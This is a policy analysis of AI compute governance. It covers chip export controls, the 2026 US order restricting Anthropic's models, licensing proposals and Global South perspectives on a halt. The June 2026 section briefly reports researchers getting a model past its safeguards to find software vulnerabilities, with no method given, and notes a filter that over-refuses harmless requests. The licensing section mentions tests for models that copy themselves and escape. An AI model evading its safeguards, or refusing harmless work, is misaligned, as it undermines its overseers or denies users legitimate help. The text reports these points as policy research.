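### The 2025 count, and who owns the machines

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu repeated the census in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), adding three European providers. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported the counts. Other press accounts put the number of countries with AI chips at 32 instead of 33.

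| | Lehdonvirta and colleagues, October 2023 | Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | 6 | 9 |
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| Countries with AI chips | 30 | 33 |
| Countries with chips for training | 17 | 24 |
| Countries with chips only for running models | 13 | 9 |

Seven more countries had gained chips suited to training, which is some evidence that advanced chips do spread. But in South America, Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Peru each had one region with AI chips in 2023, and only Brazil did in 2025. South Africa was still the only African country with any. The chips in the other three South American countries had all been V100s, so perhaps the providers retired them or the second census no longer counted them. In either case, those countries would have dropped out of the count because they got no newer chips. Parts of Southeast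 Asia did better. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), three American cloud companies run or have announced regions in Indonesia, and two of them have done so in Malaysia.

Besides location, Hawkins and colleagues examine which countries' companies own the data centers and which countries' companies sell the chips. According to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, US companies operate 87 AI hubs worldwide. Only 26 AI hubs are in the United States, so American companies operate at least 61 in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* gives an initial estimate that American companies operate 48 percent, weighted by investment, of a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. The paper adds that the US government could use these operators to regulate chips it has already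 allowed to be exported.

*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome* (2023), a paper on the role of Global South countries in governing catastrophic AI risk, argued that these countries could host crucial data centers because they have cheaper space, and that some existing sites, such as those in South Africa, are probably already large enough for a training cluster. A country with an American-run data center can inspect the building, but the operator also answers to American law, which weakens the hope that hosting machines will give the country a say in governing AI. The US Cloud Act of 2018, for instance, lets American police demand data from American companies wherever they store it.

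This kind of dependence arises even without security measures. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a survey by Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, covers the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments that want control over their own AI. These products give buyers more control at home, but they often change the form of the dependence instead of ending it. Supply deals already carry political conditions, too. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* cites a New York Times report that an Emirati firm agreed to avoid Chinese technology in exchange for Nvidia chips, while African officials were reportedly negotiating with Huawei to fit existing data centers with Chinese chips.

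### The LLM Mirage

In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, who work on AI and national security at the University of California, Berkeley, make the most direct case against regulating AI through compute. The mirage is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the compute used to build it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. Gupta and Reddie argue that small systems can be deadly. Ukraine's military uses models roughly a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on chips about 14 times less powerful than a top data-center chip. It also takes little compute to train software on Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset for identifying radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

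Gupta and Reddie also argue that rules based on compute sort countries by their alliances and their place in the supply chain, and favour large firms, which can afford the paperwork, over small laboratories, which often cannot. They say that for the Global South this "security-through-scarcity model" means "enforced technological underdevelopment". Thresholds hinder local developers, who end up renting AI services and infrastructure from Northern companies. Meanwhile, surveillance tools far below any threshold reach Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, where people experience them as automated over-policing, exclusion through biometric checks and the suppression of dissent.

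They offer little evidence for the claim about underdevelopment. Their source is a 2025 conference paper about whose knowledge counts in AI ethics, not chip supply, and they name no developer that a threshold shut out. The cost of reaching a threshold still gives a rough check on the claim. Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, runs at full speed and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the level at which a 2023 American executive order began to require reports, would cost about $56 million. A run of 10^25 FLOP, the level in the Sanders–Casar bill, would cost about $6 million. MIRI's draft treaty would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $560,000, and would require approval starting at 10^22 FLOP, which would cost under $6,000. Real runs waste some capacity and cost more.

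So the charge is weak against the American reporting rule that Gupta and Reddie discuss, since a developer with $56 million can afford to file a report. It is much stronger against a strict halt, which they do not discuss, because a university department in Nairobi or Dhaka could afford a $6,000 run. The charge also fits the withdrawn US rule of January 2025 better than it fits the reporting rule. The withdrawn rule gave many countries fixed quotas of advanced chips, and a quota restricts a country whatever it plans to do with the chips.

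Gupta and Reddie's point about surveillance exports is sound but has little bearing on compute thresholds. Their source is an article on Chinese surveillance tools in Africa. An American compute rule did not cause those sales, and removing the rule would not stop them. A government could limit large training runs and also ban the export of face-recognition systems to police forces that abuse them. Gupta and Reddie are right that officials have put far more effort into limiting training runs, and a halt would probably draw more attention and money to that work.

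Their remedy could hurt the countries they want to protect. They would define weaponization by a system's capabilities or someone's intended use of it, and have US agencies test systems continuously. If the tests showed that a dangerous application runs on a cluster of mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds immediately, extending controls to the cheaper hardware that laboratories in poorer countries are more likely to own. The researchers don't want a halt either. They write that "pushing the frontier should be encouraged rather than discouraged" for the sake of competitiveness, and acknowledge that their position as American researchers risks reproducing a state-centered view of security.

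Their best argument, that small systems can kill, also doesn't apply to superintelligence, since nobody expects a drone's targeting software to escape human control. The efficiency gains that let Chinese companies train strong models on permitted chips are a problem for a halt, as MIRI's researchers admit.

### Capacity before any halt

*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) collects figures on what else holds poorer countries back. Chinasa Okolo runs the research organization Technecultura, and Mubarak Raji is a Nigerian lawyer studying in Illinois. They report that 27 percent of people in low-income countries and 37 percent in Africa use the internet, against 67 percent worldwide. An estimated 70 percent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by age ten. China holds 69.7 percent of AI patents and the United States 14.2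 percent. The United States has almost half of the world's data centers, and training a single leading model may cost $1 billion by 2027.

African governments have responded with a declaration on AI, which 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed in 2025, and a proposed $60 billion fund. The money would also have to support young companies and basic infrastructure.

These figures weaken any claim that a halt would be the main barrier keeping African or South Asian developers from the frontier, but they don't show that a halt would be harmless. Okolo and Raji describe a cycle in which wealth in AI buys influence over the rules, and the rules then protect the wealth. A freeze at today's level would take away the chance, however small, to break out of that cycle by catching up. Losing that chance might matter most to India, which had chips for training in 2023, and to Brazil.

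Under a halt, citizens would lose less at first than developers. Microsoft, which sells AI tools, estimates in *Global AI adoption in 2025* (2026) that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used such tools at the end of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the South. Most of those users rely on services that other people built, and MIRI's draft would leave those services running. But according to GZERO Media's *Welcome to the new digital divide*, many people in China and parts of the Global South see AI as a path to higher productivity and faster growth. To them, a halt would look like a cap on growth that others had already enjoyed.

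### Taking data and withholding chips

Writers who call both unfair data collection and chip restrictions colonialism can miss that a single policy may help with one and hurt with the other. A company that takes people's data on unfair terms wrongs those people, and the remedy is law that limits collection or gives them a share. When a government refuses to let a country buy chips, it wrongs that country's developers, and perhaps its whole economy, so the remedy is to supply chips.

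A halt would reduce extraction somewhat. If nobody could train a larger model, the leading companies would have less reason to gather more text, images and recordings, or to hire people in Kenya and the Philippines to label them for low pay. Those workers would also lose the wages. Most of the tracking that Couldry and Mejias describe would continue, because advertising, credit scoring and workplace monitoring use models far smaller than any a halt would forbid. Enforcement would also add some extraction, since inspectors from two great powers could see its records of who computes what.

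Data protection law deals with this wrong much more directly. Okolo and Raji count 38 African countries whose data protection laws already include rules on automated processing, though they think these laws are not enough to regulate AI. Countries can strengthen them without waiting for a treaty on superintelligence.

A halt's effect on the supply of chips would depend on its design. A cap on the size of training runs would constrain an American company more than a Kenyan one, because only the American company was about to exceed it. But under MIRI's 16-chip limit outside monitored facilities, a university in a country without such a facility would have to rent time abroad or persuade somebody to build one nearby to use more than 16 chips. The 2025 census suggests that few countries have a facility that could be converted. Export controls on countries outside the agreement would restrict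 supply the most.

Chip manufacturing is a deeper source of conflict. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI chips and concludes that they are workable only while a few firms make the chips, and that this period is ending. Governments enforcing a halt would thus have a reason to discourage new chip industries in India or Brazil, even peaceful ones. People who want poorer countries to control their own technology want those industries to exist. Generous access to foreign data centers would not settle this disagreement, because the machines would remain under foreign control.

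The critique of data colonialism can also be a reason not to want more chips. If appropriation happens wherever people are connected to digital infrastructure, an American company's new data center in Lagos extends it. Hawkins and colleagues note that data centers also use energy, water and land, which burdens the places that host them. Readers persuaded by Couldry and Mejias could reasonably welcome a halt, or at least not regret it, though those who find the census more persuasive would want to know when the chips will arrive.

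### Who has argued against a halt

Couldry and Mejias, Mohamed and his co-authors, and Png all published before the first prominent calls to pause AI development in 2023, so they could not have been responding to those calls. Lehdonvirta and colleagues study regulation through compute in general and use "North" and "South" as an analogy. Gupta and Reddie borrow the language of securitization and underdevelopment to criticize American export policy. Okolo and Raji want education, money and real participation in making the rules. The decolonial case against a securitized halt is therefore largely other people's extension of this literature. Others can also extend it the opposite way, as Lehdonvirta and colleagues do when they cite Png for the idea that compute governance could empower weak states.

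The extension is fair about who writes the rules, because Png's objection to processes that Northern institutions design and then open to others largely applies to a treaty whose council begins with two members. The extension is weaker where it assumes that the danger is a Northern invention, since none of these works tries to show that superintelligence would be safe.

The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, as Okolo and Raji summarize it, groups the risks under four headings: the environment, system faults such as bias and poor data protection, structural effects such as unemployment and unequal access, and threats to African values. None of the headings is loss of control of a superintelligence. A government that shares these priorities would have little reason to join a halt without getting something in return.

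## 2022 to 2026: chip export controls and tracking in practice

A government deciding whether to join a halt could also look at how the United States has already used similar powers. Export controls legally restrict selling or transferring a technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The United States has applied them to AI chips since 2022 and applied them to two AI models in 2026. A halt would use many of the same tools, though these controls were never meant to stop superintelligence.

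### From China to its neighbors

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It defined the chips by their processing power and by how fast they exchange data with one another. Gupta and Reddie describe the aim as slowing China's military modernization. US citizens and permanent residents also needed a license to help make advanced chips in China, and some left their jobs there.

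Nvidia soon sold China a version of its leading chip with slower connections, and BIS restricted that version too in October 2023. It also extended the license requirement to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared buyers there would resell chips to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, and by May 2025 the Trump administration was preparing controls on Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Carnegie expected the smuggling to move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. Controls aimed at China had spread to other countries because chips are easy to resell, and a halt would have the same problem with any country that stayed outside it.

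Researchers disagree about how well the controls worked. The security researcher Muhammad Amir argues in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* that they moved China's capability instead of stopping it. He cites the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which within a year was making advanced processors for a Huawei phone. But making a phone processor falls far short of building a training cluster, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no H100s for rent in China in October 2023. The controls seem to have slowed China's progress without stopping it.

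### The AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip controls to almost the whole world and sorted countries into three groups.

| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | The United States and 18 partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Almost no restrictions |
| Middle group | Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Nigeria, Israel, Poland and Switzerland | 50,000 H100-equivalents per country for 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with an agreement between governments |
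| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia and others | Banned, as before |

A company in the middle group could also buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license. Large cloud providers that met strict security and reporting standards could exceed the national caps, but could put no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country and 25 percent in the whole group. American providers had to keep most of theirs in the United States. The rule also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which companies could send only to firms headquartered in allied countries. The rule would thus have legally required the uneven geography of the cloud, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues attributed partly to economies of scale.

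Every country in Africa, Latin America and South Asia fell outside the group of close allies, as did much of Eastern Europe. The European Commission therefore objected on the day the rule was announced, saying it divided EU members. India and Israel also complained. The rule let countries negotiate a larger cap but did not specify how a country could join the close allies. The Carnegie Endowment thought a clearer path would weaken the impression that Washington meant to exclude the Global South permanently.

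The caps were still generous compared with a strict halt. A company with 1,700 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling for new training runs in MIRI's draft treaty, in about a week. A company in Nairobi would thus have had far more freedom under the Diffusion Rule than under the draft, though the draft would also bind its American competitors. Someone who objects mainly to unequal treatment might therefore prefer the draft, while someone who objects to limits on development would prefer the rule.

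Complaints from the middle group did not help all its members equally. Carnegie's proposal would have moved Israel and Poland up to the favored group and given India a larger cap, because the United States wanted better relations with them or saw little risk of smuggling. It would also have cut the license-free allowance from 1,700 chips to about 300, which would then have doubled yearly for three years. These changes would have helped a large country with something to offer but might have hurt a startup in a small one.

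### From security to bargaining

The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It cited burdens on American industry and damage to diplomatic relations, and said little about the dangers the rule was meant to prevent. Gupta and Reddie call this "objective drift". They argue that because Washington never defined the misuse it wanted to stop, a security policy could turn into a negotiation over commercial advantage.

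The withdrawal alone is weak evidence for Gupta and Reddie's argument, because a rule that offends allies can damage security. Controls on China depend on Japan and the Netherlands, which also restrict sales of chip-making equipment. Stronger evidence came in December 2025, when President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government got a quarter of the revenue. The H200 computes about as fast as the H100, the chip the Diffusion Rule used as the unit for its national quotas, and has more memory. Less than a year earlier, the US government had planned to limit how many such chips India could buy.

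BIS wrote the change into its rules in January 2026. Chips below certain limits on processing power and memory speed now get case-by-case review instead of a presumed refusal. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) lists the conditions, which include third-party testing, a ban on military use and a 50 percent cap on sales. It also quotes Maxwell Roberts, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in Washington, who doubts that BIS can verify what happens to the chips after they arrive. The sales also have a strategic rationale, since Chinese firms that can buy good American chips have less reason to build their own. A revenue share, however, is hard to justify as a defense against the Chinese military.

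Smaller buyers faced similar bargaining. Researchers at Fudan describe a BIS draft leaked in March 2026 that would have required a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world. Purchases of fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have faced light rules, while larger ones would have needed prior approval. For more than 200,000 chips, the buyer's government would have had to give security assurances, and the buyer would have had to make "matching investment" in American AI. These terms followed the example of the United Arab Emirates, which had removed Huawei equipment and promised to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI over a decade.

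Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai warned that American officials might claim a right to enter foreign data centers and read their operating logs, leaving them in the host country but under American supervision. Fudan's account is hostile to Washington, but Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official who thought the draft could help prevent smuggling, also worried that the government wanted to use licenses as leverage over allies. The government withdrew the draft on March 13, after Nvidia's shares fell and White House officials disowned it.

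### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's "backdoors"

Export controls have mostly relied on paperwork, so regulators can lose track of a chip that is resold abroad. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act to address this, and members of the House of Representatives introduced a similar bill. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that advanced chips be able to verify their location before export. Exporters would have to report credible signs that a chip had been moved, transferred to another user or tampered with. The department could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. The Commerce and Defense Departments would also have a year to study whether to require further mechanisms, including ones against unauthorized use. The bill had not become law by March 2026, when Fudan researchers still described location checks as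 something Washington might one day require.

The simplest form of location verification measures how quickly a chip answers a trusted server. The server sends a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply but not speed it up, so a chip in Beijing cannot pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. Someone who extracted the key could still make another device answer for the chip. The method gives only a rough location and does not reveal what the chip computes, so it threatens privacy much less than the register of users does.

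Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected tracking and shutdown features in an August 2025 post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that any control built permanently into hardware is a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will find. He cited the Clipper chip of 1993, an encryption device for which the US government would have held spare keys, and in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and the bill's immediate requirement was location checking, which doesn't require a way to switch chips off. Reber's worry is more reasonable given that the bill also called for a study of further mechanisms. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install, which suggests that the company objected to controls being compulsory and permanent.

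On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market that Washington had just allowed Nvidia to sell again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. It gave no public evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that one existed. Beijing may also have wanted to push buyers toward Chinese chips. Whatever the motive, a proposal in Congress was enough to make a buyer's government treat American hardware as a possible spying device. A halt that relied on such features would need China to trust them, and China probably wouldn't trust a design that only an American company and American officials could inspect.

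### The June 2026 order

The closest thing to a shutdown of advanced AI came through export law and needed no special hardware. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners working on cyber defense. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards against misuse. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and their report reached the government.

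On June 12 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign person could use either model. The letter applied to foreigners "wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which included Anthropic's own foreign employees in California. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

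On June 26 the department let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an incentive to minimize the problem, but the Commerce Department's AI testing center agreed that the safeguards were very strong. In the same post, the company promised the government early access to important new models and significant computing power for official testing.

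The legal route was also unusual. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists the letter's two claimed grounds, a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule that lets BIS privately tell a company it needs a license. That rule is in a section about foreign military-intelligence users, but the letter covered all foreigners. Just Security notes that BIS has often sent such letters to firms that sell chip technology to China. The department did not publish this one, which became public when Bloomberg printed it four days later. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

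An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog asks whether an AI company exports anything when it answers a foreigner's prompt, since the model never leaves the country. American law recognizes "deemed exports", in which someone gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. But those rules were designed for technical knowledge, and Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, doubts that they clearly cover access to an online service. He adds that controlling use this way requires companies to monitor their customers and judge their intentions. This monitoring could matter more for privacy than the 18 days without a model.

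### How other countries reacted

The immediate harm was small, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept running, but some users lost a great deal. In TechCentral's *The US just showed it can switch off our AI*, Dewald van Staden, who runs a startup in South Africa, said he checked his 275 software agents on Sunday morning and found they had stopped working. He called the order a total embargo on top-tier AI and compared it to rich countries' hoarding of COVID-19 vaccines. The comparison exaggerates what happened, since Americans lost access too and rival models remained available, but it fits the letter better, because the government had meant to cut off only foreigners.

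A senior official in India, which had joined Anthropic's cyber-defense program only weeks earlier, said the government would raise the US order through diplomatic channels. *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI* (Das and Aryan, 2026) quotes Pankit Desai, head of the security company Sequretek, calling the order a "weaponisation of technology". The government began work on AI infrastructure under domestic control. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, pointed out that this plan still depends on the United States, which restricts chips as well as models. He recommends smaller open-source models, Indian or Chinese, and opposes spending tens of billions of public dollars to catch up (The Indian Express, *Anthropic halts access to new AI models after US order*, 2026).

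African commentators reached similar conclusions from a weaker position. The Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* describes how Washington treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, so American companies sold weakened products abroad. It attributes the collapse of those controls to open-source alternatives, European pressure and commercial demand, and notes that African states benefited without shaping the outcome. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, calls access that a foreign regulator can revoke "a subscription with a kill switch". He doesn't think African countries can train frontier models this decade and would have them run small open models that nobody can recall. Supporters of a halt fear open models because they can't be recalled. A treaty that stopped the release of stronger open models would leave poorer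 countries with the ones they had already downloaded and more dependent on foreign services for anything better.

The June order made no exception even for citizens of allies such as France and Germany, which were in the Diffusion Rule's favored group. The European Commission said that such measures must not discriminate against partners. Researchers quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* disagreed over whether Europe should build its own models or secure access to American ones by contract. Dada, in *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot*, wants "middle powers" to bargain together, using assets such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. She names only rich countries, so such a coalition could restrain Washington and still leave out Nigeria or Bangladesh, which have no comparable share of the supply chain.

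### Function creep and changes of purpose

Between 2022 and 2026, American controls expanded from chips for China to chips for most of the world, and then to the replies a model sends to a foreigner in California. Extending the rules to countries through which chips reached China was ordinary enforcement that served the original purpose, and critics weaken their case if they call it function creep. The June order is a much clearer example of function creep, because officials used a power designed for goods and technical secrets to withdraw a consumer service. The controls also spread informally when the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

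The H200 sales are the best evidence of a change of purpose, which is different from function creep. The power stayed the same, but officials began using it to earn revenue and attract investment. Revenge may also have motivated the June order. Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Nobody has shown that this dispute caused the order, but it is hard to rule out because the order came in a secret letter without published reasons.

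The government also withdrew the Diffusion Rule before companies had to comply, abandoned the March draft and lifted the June order within three weeks. Business pressure and diplomatic protest worked quickly in these cases, but a permanent treaty might be harder to undo. There is much less evidence that officials used chip controls to watch what ordinary people compute. That is only mildly reassuring, because these controls mainly govern who may receive a chip or use a model, while a halt would also have to govern what people do with the chips they already have.

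### What a halt would share with these controls

A halt enforced through chips would rely on the same few suppliers as the export controls, and probably on the same American agency, license forms and customer checks. It would also have the same capacity problems. According to the Carnegie Endowment, American officials needed months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, and a worldwide halt would require many such decisions.

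Export controls are meant to keep the United States ahead, so they leave American companies free to build stronger models, whereas a halt would stop those companies first. The June order took away a finished model but let Anthropic go on training the next one, which is almost the reverse of what MIRI's draft proposes. The episode shows that officials can shut down a service in an evening. Amir treats it as evidence that a pause cannot work, but nobody paused development in June, so it is weak evidence about whether a government could.

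Smuggling is a bigger problem for a halt than for export controls. The controls can be worthwhile if they slow a rival by a year or two, even if many chips get through, but a halt that a single defector could defeat has to stop nearly all smuggled chips. The best answer from supporters of a halt is that China is the main destination for these chips, so a treaty that China signed and helped enforce would remove much of the demand.

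A treaty could also limit the discretion that made the June order alarming abroad. It could fix numerical thresholds, require published reasons, allow appeals and set an expiry date for emergency measures. Anthropic asked for something similar when it said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. These safeguards would cover only decisions made under the treaty, so Washington could still refuse chips to a member state over a trade dispute unless the treaty forbade that too.

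## 2023 to 2026: digital-rights organizations on licensing and compute thresholds

In 2026 Anthropic asked for a transparent approval process set out in law, similar to the licenses that AI companies and researchers had proposed in 2023. Digital-rights organizations have written much more about licenses and open models than about halting superintelligence, so their arguments on those subjects are the best available guide to how they would judge a halt.

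### The licenses proposed in 2023

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to take licenses away. Models would have to pass tests before release, including one for whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman said existing models didn't need licenses. He had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work. He also thought America's power over chips and AI companies could help it set standards that other countries would need to work with.

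*Certified Safe* (2024) names Jason Matheny, head of the think tank RAND, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley as others who agreed. To get a license under the senators' framework, a developer would have needed risk management, testing before release, rules for its training data and a system for reporting incidents. Regulators could have audited applicants.

The most detailed proposal came in July 2023 from 24 researchers, eight of them affiliated with companies that develop AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) describes two possible licenses. To release a model widely, a developer would have to show that it met safety standards, which might include checking for dangerous abilities, letting outside experts examine the model and monitoring it after release. To develop a model at all, it might need protection against theft, a register of safety incidents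 and a risk assessment before each new training run. The United States similarly requires permission to test experimental aircraft. The researchers give two reasons for regulating models before release, which are that someone could steal them and that companies already use unreleased models internally.

Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers excessively, and they wanted subsidies for small firms that had to comply. They also wanted regulators to collect only the sensitive information they clearly needed, though regulators might have to inspect sites and demand documents. A halt would need similar powers, but developers could not exceed its limit by passing a safety test.

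### The thresholds that governments adopted

Neither the United States nor the European Union adopted these licenses. IEEE Spectrum notes that the White House declined to require them in its 2023 executive order. Governments used compute thresholds to decide which developers had to report or take precautions.

| Rule | Threshold | What it required above the threshold | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and safety tests | President Biden signed it in October 2023; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
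| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Testing, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and securing the model | These duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Published safety information and incident reports, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year | It took effect in January 2026 |

None of the three required developers to get permission to train. But Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense, so Congress never voted on the rule. The order also covered computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, compared with 16 in MIRI's draft treaty. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), influential scholars in China have also called for thresholds.

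Fixed thresholds cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* cites a count of 25 models above the EU's line. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 165 by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26 FLOP, with the number growing faster each year. A law written for a few giant companies could thus reach much smaller ones without a vote to extend it. As algorithms improve, the same law can also miss dangerous models. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* therefore call updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. If a halt relied on thresholds, whoever could update them would control how far the ban reached.

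### Code as speech

Digital-rights organizations fought government licensing of software long before 2023. In the 1990s the US government required a license to publish strong encryption programs where foreigners could get them. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who had written one, sued with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American nonprofit. In 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that source code is speech and that the license requirement was an unlawful restraint on publishing it. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before it could do so. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case the Ohio branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) supported.

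A license to release an AI model would also make someone get permission before publishing. The comparison is weaker for the file's contents, because programmers write source code partly for other people to read, while a model's weights are produced by training and nobody can yet read them well. Courts have also let governments restrict what code does. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld an order that stopped a magazine from posting it.

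The speech argument matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. If a government banned publishing weights, judges would have to decide whether the danger justified restricting what people may publish. A cap on training compute is harder to attack as censorship because it applies regardless of what the model might say. Foreigners abroad generally can't rely on the First Amendment, but they can appeal to international law. The London-based free-expression organization ARTICLE 19 is named after the article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights that protects sharing information "regardless of frontiers". Export controls on models conflict with that principle more directly than limits on training do.

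In early 2024 the Commerce Department asked the public whether it should restrict open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit, warned in its reply that broad regulation of open models "based on speculative risks" could undermine democratic values (CDT 2024). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) was more ambivalent and asked officials to weigh the benefits and harms at every degree of openness, including benefits to one group that come at another's expense. That July the department recommended monitoring open models but not restricting them for now.

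A year earlier, EFF (2023) had written that there is "no inherent danger" in open-source AI, because openness is a choice that developers make. Publishing a harmless model doesn't make it harmful, but nobody can withdraw an open model that turns out to be dangerous, and EFF's statement doesn't help decide what to do about one.

### Jeremy Howard and the concentration of power

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, thought licensing would be most dangerous if AI became extremely powerful. His essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) began as a critical review of the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, who thank him for feedback. Howard compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. He argues that a regulator who demands such a guarantee forces companies to keep the model to themselves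 and offer the public only a narrow service, such as ChatGPT.

Howard argues that people inside the company could still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build a better one, which would widen their lead. If AI became the most powerful technology in history, a few companies could become stronger than states. Others would then steal the model or spend perhaps $100 million to train their own. He concludes that licensing would concentrate power without containing the technology. If AI progress stalled instead, he thinks licensing would be unnecessary but not disastrous.

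*Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, recommended Howard's essay for its "basic truths". In October 2023, more than 1,800 people signed a statement organized by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The statement called it naive at best and dangerous at worst to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society.

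Howard's critics can partly answer his concern about concentrated power. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in their 2023 paper that regulation can strengthen incumbents and that its designers should actively counteract this. Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung, two of the paper's lead authors, had also helped write a 2020 proposal that AI companies promise to share extreme profits. But the 2023 paper says little about how a licensing agency would keep power dispersed, so Howard was right that it treated a central problem only briefly.

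His alternative, giving everyone the full model, depends on defenders gaining more from it than attackers do. He reasons that most people are not malicious and that wide access lets more experts find and counter threats. This is plausible for software flaws, which programmers can often fix quickly, but much less plausible for an engineered disease, because one attacker can be enough and a vaccine takes months. Bostrom imagined a panopticon in response to the same problem.

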